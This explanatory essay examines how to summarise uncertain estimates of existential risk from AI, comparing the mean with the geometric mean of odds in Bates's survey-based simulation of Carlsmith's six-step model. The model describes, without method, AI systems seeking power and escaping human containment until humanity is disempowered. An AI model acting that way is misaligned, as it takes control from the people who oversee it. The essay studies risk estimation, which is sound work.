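# Mean or geometric mean: how to summarise an uncertain estimate of AI existential risk

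## The question and the model behind it

An existential catastrophe is the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or a permanent loss about as bad. Some researchers think advanced artificial intelligence could cause one, and some have tried to estimate how likely that is. There are no past cases to count, so every estimate is somebody's judgement. One way to make such a judgement easier to inspect is to break the catastrophe into steps, assign a probability to each, and multiply the probabilities.

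But the people who supply those probabilities are unsure of them and disagree with one another. To account for this, an analyst can vary the inputs and repeat the multiplication thousands of times. The result is a distribution over risk, which is a set of possible risk values with a weight on each. Reducing it to a single number requires averaging, and there is more than one way to average.

Alex Bates (2022), in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, ran 5,000 simulations of this kind on answers from a survey. Bates came to the subject from health economics and posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as Froolow. The mean risk across the simulations was 9.65%, while the geometric mean of odds for the same results was 1.6%. Bates put forward 1.6% as the best estimate of the risk. Several readers on the forum objected that a geometric mean over possible worlds is not a probability that anyone should act on.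 Who is right depends partly on what the simulated numbers represent, and therefore on the model that produced them.

### Carlsmith's six steps

The model comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), which examines one way AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Joe Carlsmith was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. A capable system that plans towards a goal has a reason to gain and keep power, since power helps with almost any goal. If people build such systems, get the goals wrong and then lose control of them, humanity could permanently lose its say over the future.

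Carlsmith called these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. They outperform the best humans at tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, military or business strategy, engineering and persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they have a reasonably accurate picture of what gaining power over people would achieve. Six things have to happen by 2070.

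| Step | What happens, given all the rows above | Carlsmith's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3 | Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways prove much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
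| 4 | Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5 | The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6 | That loss amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the product to about 5%.

Every probability after the first is conditional. It is the probability of that step in a world where all the earlier steps have already happened, and the multiplication is valid only on that reading:

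P(all six) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × … × P(6 given 1 to 5)

Carlsmith's 65% for step 4 is his probability that AI systems will do a trillion dollars of damage by grabbing power, assuming that people can build APS systems, have strong reasons to, and find safe ones much harder to make. He argued that in that case people are probably building systems that are both unsafe and tempting to use, which makes a serious failure a good deal more likely than it looks without those assumptions. His probability that all four steps happen is the product of their probabilities, 13.5%.

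Carlsmith gave reasons of uneven strength for each number. He based the 65% for step 1 on his own forecast of AI progress, which he did not defend in the report, and invited readers to substitute theirs. He was unsure of step 2 because collections of narrow, specialised systems might do most of the useful work without any strategic planning. He found step 3 the hardest to estimate. He expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any conditions, but he was much less sure how hard it would be to build one that behaves well under the conditions it actually meets. He also did not know how often an unsafe system would look safe. On step 5, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of subjugating everyone. He admitted he had not thought much about step 6.

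A model like this one, in which catastrophe requires every step to happen, is conjunctive. Carlsmith recognised two problems with this form. People may struggle to fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened, and so treat the steps as less connected than they are. They may also avoid very high probabilities, in which case each extra step lowers the total whether or not it should. As a partial check, he rewrote the argument with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He gave this check little weight because he had spent so long with the six-step version.

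He was equally open about his uncertainty in the total. When he used low-end and high-end values for the steps, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10% but, as Bates pointed out, did not publish which steps had changed. Many combinations of changes would give a figure above 10%. For instance, raising both of the 40% steps to 57% and leaving the rest unchanged gives 10.4%. In his newest statement, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) put the chance that frontier AI destroys or disempowers humanity in the double digits, which is consistent with the 2022 revision but no more precise.

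### Odds and averages

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen:

odds = p / (1 − p)

A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, or 1 to 4. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again, so 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2. Odds and probability are nearly equal for rare events, since 1% is odds of 0.0101, but the difference grows as the probability rises. A probability of 50% is odds of 1, 90% is odds of 9, and 99% is odds of 99.

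Suppose three estimates of a risk, 1%, 10% and 50%, deserve equal weight. Here are four ways to summarise them.

| Average | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1% + 10% + 50%) / 3 | 20.3% |
| Median | The middle value | 10% |
| Geometric mean of probabilities | Cube root of 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.50 | 7.9% |
| Geometric mean of odds | Cube root of 1/99 × 1/9 × 1, which is 0.104, turned back into a probability | 9.4% |

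"Mean" without a qualifier always refers to the arithmetic mean, the first row. The mean of a distribution over possible risks is the expected risk.

The last row shows the kind of average behind Bates's 1.6%. Multiplying the odds and taking the root gives the same result as averaging the logarithms of the odds and then undoing the logarithm. Either method works for three numbers, but the choice matters for 5,000. Bates could not get a computer to take the 5,000th root and used an approximation instead, judging it close enough to treat as correct.

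The geometric mean of odds and the geometric mean of probabilities are easy to confuse, and they nearly agree when the probabilities are small. But of the two, only the geometric mean of odds gives consistent answers for the chance that the catastrophe happens and the chance that it doesn't. On the same three estimates, the chances that it doesn't happen are 99%, 90% and 50%. The geometric mean of odds for these is 90.6%, which adds up to 100% with the 9.4% for catastrophe. The geometric mean of probabilities is 76.4%, which adds up to only 84.3% with the 7.9% for catastrophe.

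The arithmetic is the same whether the three estimates are three forecasters' answers to the same question or three values that one forecaster thinks possible, one of which is correct. Much of the dispute over 1.6% is about whether an average that suits the first case also suits the second, and which case Bates's simulation resembles.

### Uncertainty about the numbers and about the steps

Bates's essay deals with parameter uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the right input values for a model whose structure one accepts. Carlsmith's range of 1% to 40% is an informal example, because he kept the six steps and changed the numbers on them. Bates did this systematically, using a simulation that drew different survey answers for each step.

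Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about whether the model has the right steps, connected in the right way. Carlsmith gave examples of how his own model could be wrong. Somebody might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, with no strong incentive, or deploy a dangerous one by accident although nobody found it attractive. A system that lacks one of the three APS properties might seek power anyway. Each of these could lead to catastrophe without satisfying one of the six steps, so Carlsmith described the product of the steps' probabilities as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI by 2070. He thought adding a percentage point or two might cover the difference, and called that adjustment "especially unprincipled".

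The distinction matters here because varying the inputs cannot reveal a path the model leaves out. Bates searched the forums where people discuss AI risk for any model that spelled out its steps and put a probability on each. He found eleven: Carlsmith's report and ten reviews of it, which gave new numbers for essentially the same structure. Bates adapted that structure to a slightly different question and left structural uncertainty for a later essay, warning that the results hold only under "quite specific structural assumptions". All 5,000 simulated risks therefore share one structure, and their spread reflects disagreement about the probabilities of the steps but not the chance that the structure is wrong.

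### The prizes

Bates wrote the essay for a 2022 contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund offered prizes for work that would change its mind about AI, so the difference between 1.6% and 9.65% could have been worth a lot of money. Nick Beckstead, who announced the contest, published the probabilities that entrants had to shift. The relevant one was a 15% chance that, if people develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, humanity will go extinct or drastically curtail its potential through loss of control of AGI. The fund defined AGI roughly as AI that could cheaply replace human labour, or that transforms the economy as much as such AI would.

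An analysis that moved this figure down to 7% or up to 35% would earn $500,000, and one that moved it below 3% or above 75% would earn $1.5 million. Bates therefore treated 3% as the threshold for a major change.

The 15% and Carlsmith's 5% are answers to different questions. Carlsmith's total includes a 35% chance that nobody can build the systems by 2070. Without that first step, his remaining probabilities multiply to about 8%, so the gap is closer to a factor of two than three. The comparison is still inexact, because APS systems are not quite the same as AGI. Beckstead called Carlsmith's probabilities "pretty reasonable" and his bottom line perhaps somewhat low.

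Which of those thresholds the essay's estimate meets depends on the choice of average. A risk of 1.6% is well within the range for the $1.5 million prize. A risk of 9.65% is between 7% and 15%, so it qualifies for neither of the big prizes. The median of Bates's simulation was just under 3%, almost exactly at the threshold for the $1.5 million prize.

The rules are also relevant. Beckstead explained that the fund's probabilities were fair betting odds, meaning he would be roughly indifferent between betting for and against the event at those odds. On that reading, a 15% probability makes $15 a fair price for a promise of $100 if the catastrophe happens, ignoring the difficulty of collecting. Bates conceded that one could "argue the toss" over whether 1.6% was the fair betting figure. He found the fund unclear about which average it would bet on, and preferred to stress the shape of the distribution.

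The fund never ruled on it, because FTX filed for bankruptcy while the contest was still open. The fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead added a note that the prizes were now very unlikely to be paid.

Open Philanthropy (2023) then ran a smaller contest as a "spiritual successor" to the first, with $225,000 for six winners. It drew 135 submissions, and Bates's essay took one of the two $25,000 third prizes. Schukraft wrote in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every argument and conclusion in the winning entries, and that they had liked some entries for arguing crisply towards a conclusion they rejected. Schukraft did not say whether Bates's was one of those, so the award is not evidence that the judges accepted 1.6% as the risk.

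## How survey answers become a distribution over risk

Carlsmith and his ten reviewers had already published numbers for the six steps, but Bates thought that Carlsmith's model combined two kinds of disaster, one in which AI escapes human control and one in which people deliberately misuse it. The Future Fund was asking only about loss of control, so Bates wrote a new survey to fit that question.

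### The survey

Bates advertised the survey in October 2022 with a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI Risk Microdynamics Survey* (Froolow, 2022). The survey also went to readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten and of LessWrong, a forum where people discuss rationality and AI. Forty-two people answered, and 14 of them described themselves as full or marginal experts. Concern about AI is common in all three places, and Bates expected that to push the answers up.

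The survey has six steps, like Carlsmith's model, but Bates dropped Carlsmith's first step, which the fund's question takes for granted, and added one in which nobody deliberately gives an AGI a catastrophic task. Another step is looser than Carlsmith's. He required AI systems to seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage, whereas Bates asked only whether an AGI would encounter inputs that give it the power to do a lot of damage.

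| Step, given all the rows above | All 42 respondents | 14 self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build AGI systems and use them for real tasks | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems, which pursue the goals people intend, are at first much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives an AGI a task that would be catastrophic for humanity | 62.5% | 69.3% |
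| An AGI meets "high-impact" inputs, with which it could do great harm | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Its power grows until roughly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Overall risk, when asked directly | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The percentages in the table come from pooling, or combining several people's probabilities for one event into a single probability. Bates pooled the answers to each question with the geometric mean of odds and multiplied the six results. The product is close to what respondents said when asked directly for the overall risk, and Bates took this as a sign that their answers were consistent.

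The two groups differ most on the fifth step, which Bates called containment. Experts put the chance that humanity would fail to contain a misbehaving AGI at 75.9%, while the pooled answer for everyone was 57.0%. Replacing the 57.0% in the first column with the experts' 75.9%, and changing nothing else, raises the product from 18.7% to 24.9%. That is a bit more than half of the way to the experts' 29.6%, so *'Dissolving' AI Risk* goes too far when it says this step seems to drive almost all of the difference in the overall risk.

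The fifth question was also ambiguous. In a reply to *AI Risk Microdynamics Survey*, Thomas Kwa reported answering 70% but being unhappy with the question. Kwa thought the probability was above 80% for a sufficiently capable misaligned AI, but expected the first AGI to be less capable than that unless progress was very fast. Other systems might then become powerful over the following days or years. So a respondent's answer depended on which AGI they had in mind, which may explain some of the spread in the answers.

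Bates later found other faults in the survey. Respondents had different ideas of what "alignment" meant. It was also unclear how to treat the possibility that some other disaster comes first, which Bates thought made the answers slightly too high. Ten people expected AGI in 2070 or later, outside or at the edge of the period that interested the fund, but their answers did not differ significantly from the rest, so Bates kept them.

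Perhaps the most important limitation is that each person could give only one number per question. Bates deliberately left out the option of giving a range because the simulation would generate the spread. But some respondents said one number could not express their view, for example because they thought the probability was either high or low and probably not in between. Someone who is sure that a step has a 50% chance and someone who thinks the chance is either 1% or 99%, but can't tell which, would both answer 50%. The survey therefore measures how much people disagree with one another, but not how unsure each person is.

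### Cleaning the answers

About a third of respondents typed their percentages in the wrong format, but a check question at the end of the survey caught these errors. Bates's only substantive change to the data was to replace answers of 0% with 1% and answers of 100% with 99%. Odds are undefined at 100%, because the formula divides by zero, and a single answer of 0% would make the geometric mean of odds zero regardless of the other answers. Bates reasoned that people who answered 0% or 100% meant "almost certain".

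Bates left other extreme answers unchanged, so a respondent who wrote 99.9% was treated as more certain than one who wrote 100%. Bates did not expect this to matter much to the simulation, and a rough calculation supports that. Suppose one person out of 42 answered 0% on some step and Bates had recorded it as 0.1% instead of 1%. The geometric mean of the simulated risks would fall by about a twentieth, from 1.6% to 1.5%, and the mean would hardly change. But several such answers would have a larger effect, and the survey gives no basis for choosing between 1% and 0.1% as the value for a 0% answer.

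### Drawing and multiplying

The next stage follows a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations. The simulation picks one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, then multiplies the six answers together. The result is called a synthetic estimate because its six parts usually come from six different people.

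Here is one synthetic estimate worked by hand. The answers are invented, but they are typical of the pooled figures.

| Step | Answer drawn from | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Respondent 17 | 99% | 99% |
| Alignment is harder | Respondent 4 | 80% | 79.2% |
| No deliberate catastrophe | Respondent 31 | 60% | 47.5% |
| High-impact inputs | Respondent 9 | 90% | 42.8% |
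| Containment fails | Respondent 22 | 60% | 25.7% |
| Existential catastrophe | Respondent 38 | 90% | 23.1% |

The simulated risk is 23.1%. If the fifth draw had instead been an answer of 5%, the risk would be 1.9%, about a twelfth of the simulated figure. If it had been 99%, the most pessimistic answer available, the risk would be 38.1%, less than twice the simulated figure.

Bates repeated this 5,000 times. The 42 people and six steps allow about 5.5 billion combinations, but a random sample of 5,000 is large enough to show how the full set is distributed. The 5,000 results, weighted equally, form the distribution over risk.

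The simulation picks the answer for each step separately, so it rarely uses one person's answers for all the steps. Someone who is optimistic about every step will almost always have their answers mixed with other people's. A whole-respondent estimate would instead multiply each person's own answers to all the steps.

Mixing the answers spreads the low ones across more estimates. In reply to a comment, Bates counted the respondents who had put a probability below 10% on at least one step. Five had done so once, two twice, two three times and one four times, which makes 19 low answers from ten people, about a quarter of the respondents. After the simulation mixes everyone's answers, at least 37% of the synthetic estimates should contain one or more of these low answers.

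### The results

The simulated risks had a mean of 9.65% and a geometric mean of odds of 1.6%. About half of them were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher.

Most of the mean therefore comes from the upper half of the distribution. The half of the draws below 3% can contribute at most about 1.5 of the mean's 9.65 percentage points. The top 5% of draws, about 250 of them, contribute at least 2.5 points, more than a quarter of the total.

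Bates attributed the change from 18.7% to 1.6% to accounting for uncertainty about the inputs, but that is not the only difference between the two figures. The 18.7% is a product of geometric means of odds, one for each step. This average tends to exceed the arithmetic mean when most answers are high, as they were on most steps. For example, answers of 60%, 90% and 99% have an arithmetic mean of 83% and a geometric mean of odds of 92%.

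A reader of the essay suggested calculating the mean answer to each question and multiplying the means instead. Bates tried it and got 9.74%, almost the same as the mean of the simulation. The two figures are close because the mean of the products equals the product of the means when the draws for the different steps are independent. Bates attributed the small remaining difference to unanswered questions.

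Using the mean answer at each step and ignoring the uncertainty gives nearly the same expected risk as the simulation. The simulation also gives the spread around that number, and the 1.6% comes from summarising that spread with a different average.

The 1.6% figure is also lower than nearly every respondent's own estimate, as Bates agreed. Another reader pointed out that the lowest answer in Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey of 44 people working on long-term AI risk was 1.9%. This did not trouble Bates, who said that nearly all the researchers who had estimated the number of alien civilisations also put it very high, because they had overlooked the same statistical point.

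### The checks

Bates reran the simulation on other inputs to find out whether the result depended on this particular survey.

The first rerun used only the 14 self-described experts. Their distribution was the flattest of the three main versions and had the highest geometric mean of odds. The second rerun used the published answers of Carlsmith and his reviewers, adjusted to bring them closer to the fund's question. Bates set the probability that people build the systems to 100% and multiplied the odds on the other steps by 1.5, so Carlsmith's 40% for a step became 50%. Bates chose 1.5 to match the fund's overall risk of 15% and called the adjustment completely ad hoc.

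When the simulation used the experts' answers, or the adjusted answers of Carlsmith and his reviewers, between 35% and 40% of the simulated risks were below 3%, compared with about half in the main version. The pattern held in both cases, but both results imply that we probably don't live in a world with a risk below 3%, contrary to the original claim.

Bates also ran the simulation on the reviewers' unadjusted answers and again found low risks much more common than high ones. Using these answers avoids the survey's faults, but the result applies to Carlsmith's question rather than the fund's.

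Another check was meant to show that the method itself does not create the skew. Bates varied each of Carlsmith's six probabilities 20 times, by no more than 1%, and the simulation returned almost exactly Carlsmith's original total. This is good evidence that the spreadsheet works and that wide disagreement about the inputs creates the skew, but it isn't evidence about whether the disagreement in the survey is a good guide to how uncertain we should be. In a further test, shortening the model to four steps left the geometric mean of odds about the same.

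The most damaging test came from a commenter, who pointed out that forecasters sometimes discard the most extreme answers before averaging. For example, the forecasting group Samotsvety had recently estimated the risk from nuclear weapons using seven forecasts for each part of the estimate, and had dropped the highest and the lowest. The commenter thought the case for doing this was stronger for Bates's survey, because Samotsvety consists of skilled forecasters, while Bates's respondents might include people who had hardly thought about the question or were bad at giving probabilities.

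Bates dropped the highest and lowest 10% of the answers to each question, about four at each end, and ran the simulation again. The geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%. There were far fewer extremely low risks, although the distribution still leaned towards the low end. Trimming affected the two ends differently because many answers above 99% remained. Only the containment question still had answers that differed by a factor of ten or more.

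Bates thanked the commenter and called this "an important limitation of my results which I had totally overlooked". It is serious because the treatment of about four optimistic answers per question raised the geometric mean more than fourfold. A result of 7% would have been at the fund's threshold for the smaller prize and far from the 3% needed for the larger one.

Low answers should be trimmed if they come from people who misread a question or gave it little thought, but if they are sincere and informed, trimming discards the uncertainty that Bates wanted to study. Bates doubted that anyone knows these probabilities to within a factor of ten, and compared them with the effect of a new cancer drug. Even a clinical trial that suggests the drug is 50% better than its rivals may leave open the possibility that it is no better, and AI risk has nothing as informative as a trial.

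One commenter replied that a convincing argument for putting any single step below 10%, without raising the others, would probably have won the main prize. An answer below 10% is therefore a strong claim, and respondents did not have to defend it. The trimming shows that the geometric mean depends heavily on a few answers whose quality nobody has checked, but it does not show that 7% is right and 1.6% wrong.

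### Bates's case for the distribution

The essay's main claim is that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%, and that the shape of the distribution matters more than any average of it.

Suppose that losing control of AI requires six things to go wrong in a row, and that we are very unsure how likely some of them are. We would be fairly safe if any one of them turned out to be unlikely, for example because alignment or containment was easy, even if everything else went badly. The risk is high only if all six probabilities are high. Bates compared this to sport, where the best team usually wins a league but often fails to win a knockout tournament, because one defeat eliminates it. Bates argued that people who use a single best guess for each step tend to miss this because they expect the high and low possibilities to cancel out.

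On this view, the mean describes our situation poorly and would be a bad basis for planning, because it falls between the many possible worlds where the risk is small and the few where it is very high. The argument doesn't depend much on the survey. Better experts with better numbers would still produce a distribution skewed in the same direction if they remained unsure by a factor of ten or more about some steps.

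Bates admitted that a pessimist could use the same results. If most of the possible worlds are safe and the mean risk is nearly 10%, the risk in the others must be far higher. Learning that we are not in a safe world would be much worse news than the mean suggests.

Bates compared the simulations with a risk below 3% to those with a risk above 35% to see what distinguished them. The answers about incentives were almost the same in both groups, so we would gain little by learning more about incentives. Alignment was more informative, because hardly any of the high-risk simulations had a probability of 20% or less on that step. The most informative steps were containment and deliberate misuse. Bates concluded that we would learn the most by studying containment, and advised funders to spend more on finding out whether we live in a low-risk or high-risk world.

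The model's definition of "safe" is narrow, so many of the low-risk worlds may still be dangerous. A simulation can have a low risk because its third step has a low probability, which means that somebody probably does give an AGI a catastrophic task. The model does not count the resulting disaster, because the AI is under somebody's control. Bates noted that an AI would still be killing most of us in that case. In a later essay using the same survey, Bates put the risk of catastrophe at 17.8% with deliberate misuse included and 9.7% without it.

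### What the survey cannot measure

Bates thought the weakest part of the argument was the assumption that a survey of people interested in AI risk gives a reliable distribution of the risk. Strictly, the headline result is that "the AI-interested rationalists believe there is a 1.6% risk". If these people are wrong in the same direction, the simulation carries their error into the result. Drawing more samples won't reveal the error, because every draw comes from the same 42 people's answers.

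This limitation extends beyond Bates. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) notes that experts rely on their best guesses because there is little empirical evidence on whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Lohn grants that these guesses may be the best evidence available, but recommends that policymakers also use methods for handling uncertainty that do not require a probability. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further, arguing that human extinction caused by AI is too unlike past events for anyone to estimate its odds from them.

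If that is right, it undermines the mean as much as the geometric mean. It also undermines the statement that half of all possible worlds have a risk below 3%, because that figure describes the survey answers, not the worlds. When the simulation draws a 5% for containment, it is using the answer of a respondent who thinks containment is nearly certain to work. That respondent may be right, and it is reasonable to give the possibility some weight, but Bates chose a weight of exactly 1/42 for each respondent for convenience.

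Bates also listed two limits of the model itself. The simulation treats the steps as unrelated, and Bates called the method "incredibly brittle" if they are not. It also assumes that only one AGI will ever be a concern, although containing the first would not guarantee containing a second.

Bates meant the numbers to be temporary and expected better ones from Modeling Transformative AI Risk, a larger project that was working on a more detailed model. By the time of the later essay, Bates believed the project had ended after the collapse of FTX.

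## Why the geometric mean falls below the mean

Bates got three figures for the risk from the same survey answers: 18.7%, about 9.7% and 1.6%. The differences between them are a matter of arithmetic. When we multiply uncertain probabilities, most of the results end up low and a few very high, but their mean stays the same. The geometric mean falls by an amount we can roughly predict from how widely the answers differ.

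### Spread leaves the expected risk unchanged

Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and each step has a probability of either 90% or 10%. We think both values are equally plausible, and learning one step's probability would tell us nothing about the other's, so there are four equally likely combinations.

| | Second step 90% | Second step 10% |
|---|---|---|
| First step 90% | 81% | 9% |
| First step 10% | 9% | 1% |

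The mean of the four risks is 25%. Each step has a mean probability of 50%, and if we were certain that each probability was exactly 50%, the risk would also be 50% × 50% = 25%.

This works because the table pairs every value of one step with every value of the other. The top row averages 90% × 50%, or 45%, and the bottom row averages 10% × 50%, or 5%. Adding a third step would multiply the mean again by that step's own mean, and so on for any number of steps:

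mean(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) = mean(p₁) × mean(p₂) × … × mean(pₙ)

The identity holds when the draws for different steps are independent, as they are in Bates's simulation, but our uncertainties about the different steps may well be correlated.

So becoming less sure of a step, without changing its mean, changes the typical result but not the expected risk. In the example, if both values are known to be 50%, the risk is always 25%. With the uncertain values, three of the four combinations have a risk of 9% or less, and the median and the geometric mean of probabilities are both 9%. The mean stays at 25% only because the fourth combination has a risk of 81%.

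*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018), whose method Bates borrowed, gives a larger example. It multiplies nine hypothetical factors, each between 0 and 0.2, to get the chance of intelligent life arising around a star. Setting all nine to the midpoint, 0.1, gives a chance of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have an expected 100 civilisations and a 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴ probability of being empty. Drawing each factor at random from its range instead leaves the galaxy empty 21.45% of the time.

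The expected number of civilisations is still 100 in the second calculation, because each factor still has a mean of 0.1. The spread in the factors lowers the geometric mean to about 6 and raises the chance of an empty galaxy by more than 42 orders of magnitude. Sandberg and colleagues wanted to know the chance of an empty galaxy, which depends on how much of the distribution is near zero. Bates applied their method to a product that is itself the chance of a catastrophe. The next section discusses whether the mean of that product should be called the probability.

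### High draws don't make up for low ones

High and low draws nearly cancel when the differences are small. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* gives an example in which the answers centre on 60%, and one step draws 70% while another draws 50%. The product is 50% × 60% × 70% = 21.0%, compared with 60% × 60% × 60% = 21.6%. In general, a probability d above m and another d below it multiply to m² − d², so the loss grows with the square of d. It is negligible when d is 10 points, but in the two-step example above, d is 40 points, and a high and a low draw multiply to 9% instead of 25%.

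Bates's example uses four draws of 60% followed by one of 10%. Their product is 1.3%, less than the 4.7% that six draws of 60% would give. Even if the sixth draw is 100%, the risk stays at 1.3%. Bates contrasted this with a factory, where high output on Tuesday can make up for low output on Monday because the two are added. The probabilities here are multiplied and none can exceed 100%, so their product can never be larger than the smallest of them.

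This limit applies more strictly to the AI model than to the calculation that inspired it. Sandberg and colleagues used the Drake equation to estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy. That equation includes quantities that are not probabilities, such as how many years a civilisation lasts, and a single such quantity can be in the billions and outweigh several low draws. When Sandberg and colleagues built synthetic estimates from the published values for each factor, the mean was 53 million civilisations and the median was 100.

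Low-risk worlds can be in the minority even when catastrophe requires several uncertain steps, though Bates considered their dominance "mathematically inevitable". Suppose nine respondents in ten put every step at 90%, and one in ten puts every step at 10%. The mean answer to each question is 82%, and the expected risk after six steps is 30.4%. But 53% of the synthetic estimates contain no low answer, and the risk in each of those is 53.1%, so the median is also 53.1%, well above the mean. Whether most worlds are safer than the mean suggests depends on how common the low answers are and how likely the steps are otherwise. In Bates's survey, most worlds were safer.

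The geometric mean of probabilities is more predictable, because it is never above the mean. For two numbers a and b,

(a + b) / 2 − √(ab) = (√a − √b)² / 2

The right-hand side is a square divided by two, so it can't be negative and is zero only when a and b are equal. The same inequality holds for any number of values. In the example with one dissenter in ten, the geometric mean of probabilities is 14.2%, less than half the mean.

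### Six steps between 10% and 90%

Now take a model with six independent steps, where we think every probability between 10% and 90% is equally plausible for each step. The mean for each step is 50%, so the mean risk is 50% multiplied by itself six times, or 1.56%. The risk can range from one in a million, if every step is 10%, to 53.1%, if every step is 90%.

Finding the geometric mean requires the average logarithm of a step's probability. For a quantity spread evenly between a and b, that average is

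(b ln b − a ln a) / (b − a) − 1

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, the average logarithm is −0.8307. Undoing the logarithm gives a geometric mean of 43.6% for one step. For six steps, the average logarithm is six times as large, −4.984, which gives a geometric mean of 0.68%. The geometric mean of odds is almost the same, 0.69%, because odds and probabilities are nearly equal when risks are this small. The median is also about 0.7%, and about 70% of the draws fall below the mean.

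The table shows what happens as we widen the range around 50% from nothing to everything.

| Plausible range for each step | Mean risk | Geometric mean of probabilities | Mean divided by geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50% | 1.56% | 1.56% | 1.0 |
| 40% to 60% | 1.56% | 1.50% | 1.04 |
| 30% to 70% | 1.56% | 1.32% | 1.2 |
| 20% to 80% | 1.56% | 1.04% | 1.5 |
| 10% to 90% | 1.56% | 0.68% | 2.3 |
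| 0% to 100% | 1.56% | 0.25% | 6.3 |

An analyst who used the geometric mean would report a lower risk in each successive row, even though they had learned only that the steps were harder to estimate than expected. The gap between the mean and the geometric mean is small until the ranges become very wide. Bates's mean was about six times the geometric mean of odds, and a gap that large appears only in the table's last row, where we know nothing about any of the six steps.

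The survey respondents had some knowledge of the subject, and most of their answers to most questions were high. A few very low answers can produce the same gap between the mean and the geometric mean. For example, nine respondents in ten might answer 60% to each of the six questions while the tenth gives a much lower figure.

| The tenth respondent's answer | Mean risk | Geometric mean of probabilities | Mean divided by geometric mean |
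|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, like everyone else | 4.67% | 4.67% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 2.77% | 1.59% | 1.7 |
| 1% | 2.51% | 0.40% | 6.3 |
| 0.1% | 2.48% | 0.10% | 25 |

When the tenth respondent moves from 10% to 0.1%, the mean falls by about a tenth, while the geometric mean falls to about a sixteenth of what it was. The mean changes little because both answers add little to it, but each further division of an answer by ten lowers the geometric mean by the same factor. This is why dropping about four answers from each end of every question raised Bates's geometric mean from 1.6% to about 7%. Roughly one answer in thirteen in the survey was below 10%.

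### Estimating the gap from the spread

We can usually estimate the ratio between the two averages without a simulation. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and by the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent quantities tends to follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. A product of many independent factors is therefore approximately lognormal, meaning that its logarithm is approximately normal. The university notes *Lognormal Distribution* give the example of a pollutant's concentration after successive dilutions. A conjunctive model is similar, since each step reduces the risk by an uncertain factor.

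Let m be the mean of the logarithm of the risk and s its standard deviation, which measures how far a typical value lies from the mean. For a lognormal distribution,

geometric mean = median = exp(m)

mean = exp(m + s²/2)

mean divided by geometric mean = exp(s²/2)

The mean is higher because multiplying a number by a factor changes it by more than dividing it by the same factor. If our best guess at a risk is 1% and we could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, the possible values are 0.2% and 5%. Their geometric mean is 1%, but their mean is 2.6%.

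| s | Typical error, as a factor either way | Mean divided by geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 1.0 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| 1.9 | 6.7 | 6.1 |
| 2.5 | 12.2 | 22.8 |

If the mean is 6 times the geometric mean, solving the formula for s gives √(2 × ln 6), or about 1.9, which is a factor of nearly 7 either way. With a geometric mean of 1.6%, about two thirds of the risks would then lie between 0.24% and 11%.

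When the steps are independent, their squared spreads add up:

s² = s₁² + s₂² + … + s₆²

Six equally uncertain steps would each need an s of only 0.77 to bring the total s to 1.9. That is a factor of 2.2 either way, which seems modest for a question nobody has been able to test. Each such step multiplies the ratio between the mean and the geometric mean by 1.35, so ten of them would produce a ratio of about 20. Because the s values are squared before they are added, the most uncertain steps dominate. A step with an s of 1.5 contributes 25 times as much to the sum as a step with an s of 0.3.

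An extra step widens the gap only if it adds uncertainty. Bates tested this by merging the six steps into four, and the geometric mean of odds hardly changed. Bates's explanation was that a respondent with a low answer to one part of a merged step and a high answer to the other has a low answer to the combination, so the merged step is more likely to produce a low draw than either part was. Merging eliminated the tiny risks, around one in a million, which required low draws on all six steps.

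The formula also explains the result of Bates's check in which Carlsmith's probabilities varied by at most 1%. With so little spread, the mean and the geometric mean differ by less than 0.1%, so the check would have given the same result with either average. A more informative test would have widened the spread of answers to each question while keeping their mean fixed. The mean risk would then have stayed the same while the geometric mean fell, as in the table of ranges above.

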